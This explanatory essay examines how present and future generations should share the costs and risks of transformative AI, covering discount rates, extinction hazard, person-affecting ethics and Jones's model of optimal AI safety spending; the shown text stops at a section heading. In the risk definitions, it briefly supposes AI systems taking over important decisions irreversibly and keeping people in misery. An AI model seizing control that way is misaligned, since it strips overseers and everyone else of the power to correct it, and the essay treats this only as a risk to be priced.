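# How present and future generations should share the costs and risks of transformative AI

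## What is being shared, and between whom

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An early definition, by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky in 2016, also compared it to the agricultural revolution. Some economists use a stricter definition. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reserve the term for machines that could do every economically valuable task better than people, so that production would no longer need human labour. The looser definition suits a discussion of generations, since AI could greatly change careers, pensions and medicine well before it could do every task better than people.

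Decisions about transformative AI include how quickly to develop it, how much to spend on making it safe, and whether to build its most powerful forms at all. These decisions help some people and hurt others, and those people live at different times. An eighty-year-old woman, a boy starting school and someone born in 2090 have different things to hope for and fear. Governments have faced similar problems over pensions, public debt and the climate, and economists and philosophers have developed extensive theory about them, but AI adds a danger that could prevent any future generations from existing.

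In late 2026 this is a practical question. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for laws to slow the most advanced AI development, including Anthropic's own, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that two members of Congress want to ban superintelligent systems (AI too capable for people to control) outright. The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of this somewhat below one half in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

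### Three things to divide

A decision about AI distributes the costs of caution, the risk of catastrophe, and the economic gains and losses that follow if AI succeeds. These affect different people, so a policy can share one fairly and another unfairly.

Caution takes money and time, and it reduces output. An AI company has limited computing power. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), the company divides it among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. Gan's illustrative company starts with 5 percent of its computing power in safety research, half in capability research and the rest serving customers. Raising the safety share means worse service for today's users, slower progress towards better systems, or both.

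Slower progress may be the larger cost, because it could delay medical treatments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls his father, who died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, a figure Nick Bostrom (2026) cites in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a reason against waiting. At that rate, some 15 million people die in 90 days. That is not the death toll of a 90-day delay, because a delay causes a death only if it pushes back a treatment that would have saved that person. Experiments, regulators and slow adoption may hold treatments up anyway. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe such bottlenecks as a recurring theme of the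 research they collected.

Extinction risk is the probability that all humans die within a stated period. Existential risk is wider and also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of their prospects, for instance because AI systems have taken over the important decisions and nobody can take them back. The difference matters for sharing risk between generations, because extinction kills the people alive at the time and leaves nobody afterwards to suffer from it, whereas many generations could have to live with a permanent loss of control. The timing of extinction matters too. Growiec and Prettner consider extinction immediately after an AI takeover, but also extinction much later, from side effects that build up during an economic boom, in which case one generation could enjoy the boom and a later one could die from its effects.

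Generations would also share the economic gains from AI, though economists disagree widely about how large these would be. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that limited AI would raise growth only slightly or moderately, but they argue that full automation could push growth towards 20 to 30 percent a year, the historical growth rate of computing power. An economy growing at 25 percent doubles in about three years and is roughly nine times as large after ten, so a child born a decade later could be born into a far richer world.

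That child might not own any of it. Agrawal and colleagues summarise one model in which labour's share of income falls towards zero in the long run, even though people still do some work. Income would then go to the owners of capital, such as machines, land and company shares. The online guide *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* also raises the worry that explosive growth might use up land and other things that later generations need and cannot easily replace. Some young and unborn people could therefore lose out even if transformative AI succeeds.

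### Four groups of people

The costs and risks that people alive today face differ roughly by age. Old people have few years left, so a treatment that comes five years late may come too late for them, and a catastrophe in thirty years would probably come after their deaths. The same is true of a gravely ill person of forty, so it makes sense to count that person with the old here. Many old people also live on savings and pensions, so a fall in wages hurts them less directly.

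Young people have more to gain and more to lose than older people. A catastrophe would take decades of life from them, and a cure for ageing would give them decades more, probably even if it came late. Most of them also have little to live on besides their future wages. Present generations include children, although they cannot vote and adults decide for them. "Future generations" means people not yet born.

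Those unborn people fall into two groups. The first is those who will be born whatever anyone decides about AI, and its size depends on how strictly that is read. On a strict reading, it is mainly babies already conceived, and excludes even them if one of the options might kill everybody within months. On a loose reading, the group is much larger. Barring a catastrophe, there will be twenty-year-olds in 2055, and a government planning pensions can estimate roughly how many without needing to know which individuals they will be.

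Everyone else who might live later depends on the decision for their existence. If it leads to extinction, there will be no later people at all. Even if humanity survives, a policy that changes where people work, when couples meet or in which month they conceive will change who is born, because every person grows from a particular egg and sperm. Within a few generations, the populations resulting from a fast and a slow path to transformative AI would have hardly anyone in common. Someone born in 2100 into a world damaged by hasty development could not truthfully say that a slower policy would have given them a better life, because they would not have existed under that policy. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

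How much the problem matters depends on one's view of value. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, good lives add value even if the people living them would otherwise never have existed. In his paper on timing, Bostrom counts only people alive now, which is a narrow version of the person-affecting view, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. A reader who holds the impersonal view can accept every number in such a calculation and still reject the conclusion, because the calculation leaves out most of the people the reader cares about.

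### Dangers faced once and dangers faced every year

Economists and actuaries describe danger with a hazard rate, which is the chance per year or per month that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

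The same arithmetic applies to an individual. Bostrom puts the yearly chance of death for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05 to 0.08 percent. At 0.07 percent, a person has a 0.14 percent chance of dying during a two-year wait. For someone in their late eighties, with a hazard of roughly 0.1 a year, the chance is about 18 percent. Two people of different ages can therefore agree about the dangers of AI and the speed of medical progress and still want different launch dates.

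A recurring risk is one that people face every year, such as nuclear war or the misuse of an existing technology. A one-time risk is one they face once, such as the launch of the first superintelligent system. According to the essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Bostrom wrote of one-time risks as "step risk" and the philosopher Toby Ord as "transition risk".

Suppose that launching a system carries a one-time 10 percent chance of extinction, while another hazard carries a 0.1 percent chance every year. Over a century the recurring hazard adds up to about 9.5 percent, nearly the same total, but the risk is spread differently across generations. With the launch, the people alive that year bear all of the risk of being killed, and if they survive, their descendants are free of it. With the recurring hazard, each century's people face the same 9.5 percent, and humanity lasts a thousand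 years on average (one divided by the hazard rate). Money spent on making the launch safer can help only at the launch, whereas money spent on lowering a recurring hazard can protect people for as long as the reduction lasts.

Actual AI development will probably involve both ongoing and one-time risks. In Gan's model, danger comes from each month of running the current system and from each advance to a stronger one. Slowing down prolongs the first danger and reduces the second only if safety researchers make use of the extra time. Bostrom also concedes that there may be a long series of releases rather than a single launch. Treating the risk as one-time is a simplification, and several arguments about who should bear the costs and risks depend partly on how accurate it is.

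### How economists picture the generations

Many economic models contain households that live for ever. Such a household would pay for caution and collect the reward itself, and no question of fairness between generations could arise. An overlapping-generations model drops that assumption. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares it to a photograph of the economy at one instant, with a worker in their twenties who has no savings, a saver in their forties and a retiree living off accumulated wealth all in the same frame. The simplest version has two ages. The young work, and the old live on savings and pensions, much as in *EconGym* (2025), a set of simulated economies for testing policies. If a period lasts about thirty years, the picture looks like this:

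| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation A | old | dead | dead |
| Generation B | young | old | dead |
| Generation C | unborn | young | old |
| Generation D | unborn | unborn | young |

Each row follows one generation through its life, and each column shows who is alive at the same time. The decision about transformative AI is made in period 1, when only A and B are alive. C will overlap with B later and could support B in old age, but D never overlaps with B, so anything D gives B in return for a safer world has to go through C. Pensions already work through chains like this. Economists call the basic arrangement a consumption loan, in which the young give up consumption to the old and are repaid by the next generation when they are old themselves. Extinction in period 1 would leave no one alive in periods 2 and 3.

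A social planner is an imagined decision-maker who maximises the welfare of all generations. Economists use the planner as a benchmark to compare with what real governments and markets do. The planner's answers depend on the weights the economist chooses, including any discount on later people's welfare.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Suppose a delay gives generation B extra safety worth 100, while generation A loses 30 because treatments come too late. A planner who counts both generations equally would approve the delay. The delay alone is not a Pareto improvement, because A is worse off. If B also pays A 40, the delay and the payment together are a Pareto improvement, since A gains 10 and B gains 60. The test is attractive because applying it doesn't require deciding whose welfare matters more. It has two weaknesses here. B may be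 unable to compensate A, since a dying person has little use for money, and it is unclear how to apply the test to people who would exist under only one of the policies.

### The order of the judgement

Anyone judging a proposed split has to decide early how much the welfare of later people counts, because a small change there can outweigh everything else. The next question is how much living people would pay, and what risks they would run, purely for their own sake. If self-interest already justifies a large safety budget, the case for it does not have to rest on benefits to later generations. A good plan can still fail when each generation decides in turn and none can bind the next, so anyone judging the plan also has to predict how successive generations will behave. They can then ask which burdens can be moved between generations, through debt, pensions or compensation, and which cannot.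 The last question is who acts politically for children and the unborn, who cannot take part.

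## Deciding how much later people's welfare counts

Governments compare costs and benefits at different dates by discounting, which means multiplying each future amount by a weight that shrinks with each year of delay. The social discount rate is how fast that weight shrinks per year. A benefit of £1 million in thirty years has a present value of about £412,000 at a rate of 3 percent and about £131,000 at 7 percent. Economists usually build the rate from a formula that the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey derived in 1928. Fast AI-driven growth changes only the part of the formula that concerns wealth, not the part that concerns time alone.

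### Later people may be richer

Suppose a social planner gives welfare t years away a weight of e^(−δt). Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. An extra pound benefits a rich person less than a poor one. Economists usually assume that the benefit is proportional to c^(−μ), where c is the person's consumption and μ measures the curvature of utility. Someone who consumes twice as much as another person gets half as much benefit from the pound if μ = 1, and a quarter as much if μ = 2.

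If consumption per head grows at a rate g, people t years from now consume e^(gt) times as much as people today. In today's pounds, an extra pound for one of them is worth

e^(−δt) × e^(−μgt) = e^(−(δ + μg)t)

so the discount rate is δ + μg. This is the Ramsey rule. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance that British officials followed until autumn 2026, put δ at 0.5 percent, μ at 1 and g at 2 percent. It added 1 percent for catastrophes and other risks to the whole economy, which made 3.5 percent.

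Suppose AI raised growth to 10 percent and everything else stayed the same. The discount rate would rise to 11.5 percent, and the present value of £1 million in thirty years would drop from £356,000 to £38,000. The reasoning is egalitarian. After thirty years of such growth, the average person would be seventeen times as rich as today, so if people now went without to make later people richer still, they would be moving money from the poor to the rich. The same reasoning suggests that later people should pay for some of today's caution, if there is a way to pass the cost on to them.

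But the average can mislead, because workers whose wages collapse would not be seventeen times as rich. If their consumption shrank by 1 percent a year, the rule would give a discount rate of −0.5 percent for them (leaving out the allowance for catastrophes), so an extra pound later would be worth more than a pound now.

Growth is also uncertain, and that matters more the further ahead one looks. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that consumption grows 10 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that AI disappoints and consumption stays flat. With μ = 1 and no pure time preference, an extra pound in thirty years is worth about 15 pence today, a discount rate of 6.5 percent. An extra pound in a hundred years is worth 10 pence, a rate of only 2.3 percent, and nearly all of that value comes from the chance that consumption stays flat. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which the Treasury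 commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) base their case for lower rates at long horizons on this kind of uncertainty. Ordinary fluctuations in British consumption since 1830 were too small to make the discount rate fall much at longer horizons.

Unlike extra consumption, an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise, so HM Treasury left out the growth term and used a discount rate of 1.5 percent for policies that affected health or survival. With 10 percent growth, consumption would keep 4 percent of its weight after thirty years, while a year of life would keep 64 percent. Freeman and Groom prefer to convert health into money, let that value rise by about 2 percent a year, and then apply the standard discount rate. This gives nearly the same result at today's growth rates, but an analyst who kept the 2 percent increase while growth rose to 10 percent would undervalue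 lives saved in thirty years by a factor of more than nine.

### Whether time alone matters

Since growth does not discount lives, pure time preference does most of the work when the benefit of a policy is that people survive. The differences build up over a century:

| Pure rate per year | Weight of welfare 100 years away | Deaths in 100 years that count as much as one today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
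| 0.1% | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 1.5% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 3% | 0.05 | 20 |

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, the value of people's happiness does not depend on when they live. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments and blamed the habit on weak imagination. Nicholas Stern agreed with them in his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government. He discounted later welfare by 0.1 percent a year, only to allow for the chance that humanity will no longer exist, and otherwise gave it full weight.

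The discount rates in the bottom rows of the table are hard to defend to the people whose welfare they discount. Someone in 1726 who discounted at 3 percent would have given the welfare of a person alive today about one eight-thousandth of the weight of a contemporary's. Pure time preference is also a clumsy way of favouring the living over the unborn, because it discounts the later years of living people too. At 1.5 percent, the year in which a child who is now six turns seventy counts for 0.38 of a year today.

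William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, used pure rates of 3 percent and later 1.5 percent in his climate models. In his 2007 reply to Stern, he argued that the discount rate should fit the returns people demand in actual markets. An obvious weakness of this argument is that people not yet born don't trade in those markets. The behaviour of living people is not a steady guide either. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at an average of 33 percent a year, while economists typically use about 5 percent in models of the whole economy.

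Nordhaus had a better argument, which was that Stern's method leads to an odd conclusion. Suppose scientists discover a quirk in the climate system that will cost the world 0.1 percent of its consumption every year from 2200, for ever. If utility is the logarithm of consumption (the μ = 1 case), the yearly loss is 0.001 units of utility however rich people have become. Discounted at Stern's 0.1 percent, the losses add up to 0.82 units, as much as living people would lose by giving up 56 percent of one year's consumption. Stern's method therefore implies that they should give up as much as that now to remove a tiny problem that starts in two centuries. At a pure rate of 1.5 percent, the most they should give up is about 0.4 percent of a year's consumption.

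Kenneth Arrow, another Nobel laureate, objected in 1999 that strict impartiality would require too much of the present generation. An investment that pays a positive return forever benefits an unlimited number of later people, so the present generation would have to save nearly everything. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, calculated how much. If investment returns 4 percent, δ is 0.1 percent and μ is 1, consumption should grow at 3.9 percent a year under the Ramsey rule, which requires a society to save 97.5 percent of its output. Arrow drew on agent-relative ethics, which allows people to care more about their own lives and projects than an impartial observer would. He thought a generation could likewise give more weight to its own welfare.

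Economists can avoid the absurd savings rate without giving up impartiality. With μ = 3, the same calculation gives 32.5 percent, because richer descendants gain so little from more money. That remedy helps less when extinction is at stake, since a higher μ makes a later pound less valuable but doesn't change the number of later lives. Arrow's objection therefore matters more here, but it does not support a constant yearly rate. If living people may count themselves ten times as heavily as anyone later, people in 2126 and 3026 both get a tenth of the weight. A yearly rate of 1.5 percent would reduce the weight to less than a millionth after a thousand years. Arrow's argument seems stronger as a limit on what anyone may demand of the living than as a reason to think that a death in 2126 matters less.

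### The rates governments use

The British government cut its headline discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent in October 2026. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Freeman and Groom had kept δ at 0.5 percent because they lacked good evidence about social preferences, lowered g to 1.5 percent and raised μ to 1.25. They then subtracted half a percentage point because the possibility of rare economic disasters makes it worth saving more. This gave 1.875 percent, which they rounded up to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidance. Finally, they added 1 percentage point because the benefits of most public projects rise and fall with the economy.

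US discount rates depend on the type of decision. Regulators use 3 and 7 percent, from the 2003 edition of a White House document called Circular A-4. The Biden administration replaced these with 2 percent in 2023, but President Trump's deregulation order revoked that edition (EDGI, *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). For public investment, budget director Vought's (2025) *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* restored guidance from 1992, which has a base rate of 7 percent. Officials seeking only the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal use the government's real borrowing costs, which OMB (2026), the White House budget office, puts at 1.1 percent over three years and 2.0 percent over thirty. The 7 percent figure is an estimate of what private capital earns before tax, not a judgement about the worth of later people, but applying it means that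 $1 billion of benefits a century from now counts as $1.2 million today.

None of these rates fits a decision about transformative AI well. Freeman and Groom recommend a special rate of 1.5 percent for projects that protect society in disasters, such as preparations for a pandemic. Under their recommended schedules, £1 billion of benefits arriving in a century would count for about £340 million today if they came from such a project, and £78 million if they came from a standard one. The case for the special rate is that extra resources are especially valuable to people whom a disaster has made poor. That reasoning fits an AI accident that wrecks the economy much better than one that kills everybody. Freeman and Groom also advise against relying on a standard rate for a project so large that it might change the economy's growth rate, and they would account for irreversible losses by putting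 a value on keeping options open.

### The chance that nobody will be there

Even a planner with no pure time preference has a reason to discount later welfare, because it may never occur. Officials have handled this risk loosely. The old British allowance for catastrophe, 1 percent a year, combined the end of humanity with individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, and Freeman and Groom say the guidance never specified the proportions. If the whole allowance were for extinction, it would imply a 63 percent chance of humanity dying out within a century, which nobody at the Treasury meant.

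In Growiec and Prettner's model, each person faces a yearly chance m of dying individually, and humanity faces a yearly chance M of extinction. People have no other reason to be impatient. A selfish person weights consumption in year t by the probability of being alive then, which is (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t. The person's discount rate is therefore roughly m + M, and it makes no difference to them whether they die individually or in an extinction.

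For someone who cares about a whole family line, individual deaths matter less because births replace them. If the family keeps a constant size and its head values a descendant's consumption as much as their own, the family head's discount rate depends only on M. With m at 1 percent and M at 0.2 percent, the selfish person discounts at about 1.2 percent and the family head at 0.2 percent. If both raise their estimate of M to 1 percent, the selfish person's rate rises to 2 percent and the family head's rises fivefold, to 1 percent.

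In Growiec and Prettner's variants of the model, a growing family discounts less, since more people will be there to enjoy later consumption, unless its head cares only about the average member. From a gene's-eye view, the rate falls between the selfish rate and the family's, because a child carries only half of a parent's genes. A social planner has the same long-run rate as the family. Every variant assumes the same chance of death at all ages. This keeps the mathematics simple but makes an eight-year-old and an eighty-year-old equally patient, so the model is of little use for studying how living people of different ages would disagree.

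They conclude from this that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, which is the paradox in their title. People who acknowledge a higher extinction risk become more impatient and so invest less in the future.

This is right for a railway or a sea wall, which pays off only if people are still around to use it. It should also show up in market interest rates, since people who expect humanity to end have less reason to save. Prevention is different because it changes M itself. The paper derives discount factors but does not model spending on prevention, so its claim needs a further calculation.

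Suppose every year is equally good for the family of constant size. With a hazard of M a year, its expected future is worth 1/M years, which is 500 years at 0.2 percent and 100 years at 1 percent. Cutting the hazard by 0.1 percentage points for one year only is then worth half a year of the family's welfare if M is 0.2 percent and a tenth of a year if M is 1 percent. So far the paradox holds, since the same reduction is worth less in the more dangerous world.

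Suppose the recurring hazard is replaced by a single launch that carries a probability P of extinction and leaves a background hazard of 0.2 percent a year afterwards. Cutting P by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × 500, or five years of welfare, whether P is 5 percent or 50 percent. Learning that the launch is more dangerous than expected does not lower that value, and it may well make reductions easier to find. Halving the risk is worth 12.5 years if P is 5 percent and 125 years if P is 50 percent.

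A danger that the money cannot reduce does weaken the incentive. If a rival company is going to launch its own system, with an independent 50 percent chance of killing everyone, the five years fall to two and a half. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception where people believe that an intervention would work, and they name a pause in dangerous AI development and some kinds of safety research as candidates. For a one-time risk, that exception seems to apply in most cases. People who refuse to pay for AI safety because they think the danger is great would have to believe either that nothing can be done about it or that something else will kill them anyway.

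### Surviving one danger to meet the next

The philosopher David Thorstad reached a similar result about recurring risk by a different route in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He showed that a high risk of extinction can undermine the claim that reducing the risk is enormously valuable, although many people who worry about extinction base that claim on the risk being high.

Let each century that humanity survives have value v, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century. Surviving the present century then has an expected value of v/r, which counts v for this century and a shrinking chance of v for each later one. If r is 20 percent, survival is worth five centuries of welfare. A policy that removes a fraction f of this century's risk, and does nothing for later centuries, raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is f × r × v/r, or f × v, which does not depend on r. Eliminating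 this century's risk is therefore worth one century of welfare, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent, because the survivors face the same risk again in the next century.

The policy is worth more if later centuries are better than this one. If the value of a century grows in equal steps (v, then 2v, then 3v), the policy is worth f × v/r. When the risk r is 20 percent, that is five times what it would be worth without the growth, but its value still falls as the risk rises.

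A one-time risk changes the result because survivors do not face it again. The table below keeps this century's risk at 20 percent and changes only what comes afterwards:

| Risk in each later century | Value of surviving this century | Gain from cutting this century's risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries of welfare | 5 years of welfare |
| 5% | 20 centuries | 20 years |
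| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 1,000 years |

So the argument for large sacrifices on behalf of the distant future depends on the present being dangerous and the future being safe, a combination philosophers call the time of perils. Thorstad doubts that both are true, because the risk would have to fall very far and stay low for a very long time. AI could reduce the risk if a superintelligent system under human control protected people against pandemics, wars and other AI systems. It could also create a permanent risk if each new generation of systems brings a new chance of losing control.

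The safe future matters even if it is unlikely. If there is a 10 percent chance that extinction risk stays at 0.1 percent per century, and a 90 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent, survival is worth about 105 centuries of welfare on average. Nearly all of that value comes from the low-risk case. A planner's pure time preference can greatly reduce it. At 1.5 percent a year, even an endless and perfectly safe future is worth only 67 years of present welfare, and cutting launch risk by one percentage point is worth eight months.

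### Whether never existing is a loss

These sums count a life that never begins as a loss, and many people don't accept that. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* opens with a choice between two charities. A donor could give $4,500 to save a child from malaria, and the child would live another 70 years. Or the donor could give the money to an organisation that works to prevent nuclear war, which would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If humanity's survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives, that increase amounts to ten extra lives on average, or 700 years of life. On an impersonal view, which counts those extra lives in full, the second gift seems better.

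People who hold a person-affecting view can say that the child exists and the ten others need never exist. They usually add that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, so nobody gains by being created. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this attitude in 1973 by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

Such views differ over who counts, and the differences matter a lot for AI policy. A presentist counts only people alive now, which excludes everyone not yet born, such as those who will be twenty in 2055. A necessitarian counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose, including some people not yet born. Many versions are also asymmetric, meaning they count extra lives if those lives are bad. Someone with an asymmetric view could care little about preventing a future without people, but a great deal about preventing one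 in which AI systems kept people in misery.

The main objection to person-affecting views is that they give too little weight to extinction itself. Thornley describes a disaster that ends humanity about a century from now, soon after everyone now alive has died. A presentist cannot count this as a loss. On what he calls hard views, it is wrong for living people to accept even a small loss to themselves in order to create good lives, however many and however good. A policy that reduced each living person's welfare by 1 percent and guaranteed a billion years of flourishing would be wrong on a hard view if it had no offsetting benefit for the living. Softer views permit the sacrifice but never require it.

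Impersonal views have the opposite problem, since they can demand too much of people alive now. In Thornley's example, eight billion people with wonderful lives can make their own lives barely worth living in order to shift a little probability from a short future to one that lasts a billion years. A view that simply adds up expected welfare requires them to do so even if the chance of success is below one in a million. Thornley still prefers impersonal views. He uses imaginary cases in which one person splits into two to argue that person-affecting views either face very similar problems or stop being person-affecting in spirit. Readers who trust their intuitions about ordinary sacrifice more than their intuitions about splitting people may not be persuaded.

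Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) shows how much this choice matters. It estimates that each second of delay in settling the nearby clusters of galaxies forgoes about 10^14 potential lives. Extinction would be a far larger loss than delay, because the resources will last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years wastes about 1 percent of a billion-year future, while extinction wastes all of it. For someone who adds up welfare impersonally, a reduction of one percentage point in existential risk is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

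Bostrom's figure depends heavily on discounting. Suppose that nearly everything of value comes after the launch of a superintelligent system, and that waiting lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 10 to 9 percent. The longest worthwhile delay is then ln(0.91/0.90) divided by the sum of pure time preference and the hazard rate after the launch. If that sum is 0.1 percent a year, the longest worthwhile delay is 11 years. If it is 1.5 percent, the delay is nine months. These delays are somewhat too short because they leave out the value of people's lives during the wait, but including it would still leave a drop from millions of years to months.

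Bostrom noted in 2003 that speed matters more if only existing people count, since they die while they wait, and his 2026 paper on timing works out that case. On a crude count, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths among today's eight billion people. About 62 million people die each year, so even if launching transformative AI ended all of those deaths, removing that percentage point of risk would justify a delay of about fifteen months.

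## Estimating what living people should pay for their own safety

People who care only about themselves still have a reason to pay for AI safety, because a catastrophe could kill them. Economists estimate how much these people should pay using a figure that governments already apply to road safety and air pollution.

### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the total a group of people would pay for a safety measure that saves, on average, one of them. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. Because the figure is based on small risks spread over many people, it doesn't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

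Researchers can estimate what people would pay for safety by asking them or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies rely mainly on wage data and European agencies on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of preventing one death was $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

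At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. This is a large extrapolation, because the studies usually deal with risks of around 1 in 10,000. Someone giving up a year's income would miss the last dollars far more than the first.

### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. (In an earlier paper he had asked what risks faster growth would justify.) One representative person stands for the whole population and cares only about their own welfare. This person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of T years comes a one-time danger that kills everyone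 with probability P(x), which falls as x rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life is worth V, and β discounts it for coming later. They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − P(x)) × βV, where c = y − x.

An extra dollar spent on safety costs the person u′(c), the welfare they would have got from consuming it. It raises their chance of survival by −P′(x), and survival is worth βV. At the best level of spending the two are equal, which gives the first-order condition:

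u′(c) = −P′(x) × βV.

Now multiply both sides by x, divide them by u′(c) × c, and write s for the share of income that goes to safety. Since x/c equals s/(1 − s), the condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = E × P × L.

E, the effectiveness of spending, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent (formally, −P′(x)x/P(x)). P is the risk. L is the value of the person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, or βV/(u′(c)c).

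Jones first puts rough numbers into this formula. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. He assumes that the risk is 1 percent and that spending 1 percent more on safety would lower it by at least 0.01 percent, from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. Safety should then get roughly 1.8 percent of GDP (0.01 × 1% × 180). In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year, which makes 1.8 percent about $560 billion.

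In the full model, effectiveness changes with the amount spent. The baseline risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The danger comes after ten years, when an average 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. The optimum is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. The other rows change one assumption at a time:

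| Assumption | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

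Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, typically because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

Jones gives future people weight by adding the value of their lives to V. In the last row of the table, he counts one future generation as large as the present population and values a newborn's life at twice the value of an average American's remaining life. When he adds this generation to the random runs, average spending rises to 18.4 percent and the share of runs with zero spending falls to 15.0 percent.

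### A problem with the annual figures

Jones derives that optimal spending is zero if ξ × T × W is less than one. W is what the representative person would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. That risk is 0.5%, and the person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Consumption equals GDP in the model, so W is 0.5% × 120, or 0.6. The fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, ξ, is 0.5. With T at ten years, the product is 3, so Jones concludes that people should spend a lot.

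The T in this condition appears to be a mistake. The model measures the value of life in single years of consumption but measures spending in ten-year periods, which makes the annual shares much too high. Removing half of the removable risk is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3 years of GDP, but Jones assumes that it costs a full year of GDP, so a self-interested person would turn it down. Spreading the purchase over ten years does not change this, because spending a given share of GDP for ten years costs ten times as much as spending it for one.

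With consistent units, the first dollar spent on safety in the baseline returns about 40 cents. Optimal spending is zero in every row of the table except the last, which counts one future generation and has an optimum of around 5 percent of GDP a year. Under these assumptions, whether the present generation should pay anything depends on the weight given to later people.

A higher risk would also make the spending worthwhile on selfish grounds again. With the rest of the baseline unchanged, the threshold is a risk of about 2.4 percent, and at 5 percent the optimum is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The rough calculation needs the same correction. If the spending lasts ten years, a life is worth 18 periods of consumption, not 180, and the answer drops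 to 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or about $56 billion.

That is still a large sum. It differs from the baseline's zero because the first few billion dollars reduce the risk a great deal in the rough calculation, whereas in the full model they achieve little more per dollar than the trillions that follow, which seems too pessimistic. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In the paper's baseline, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent. Customers lose some services, but the loss is far smaller than a year's GDP. The result depends on assumptions about how fast safety research progresses, which nobody has measured.

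A break-even calculation avoids some of this uncertainty. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $1 billion therefore pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years pays for itself only if it lowers the risk by about 0.09 percentage points, nearly a tenth of the total risk in Jones's baseline. Self-interest easily justifies spending billions on AI safety, but it justifies spending trillions only if the risk is higher than that baseline or there is good evidence that the spending would reduce it.

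### The same risk at thirty and at seventy

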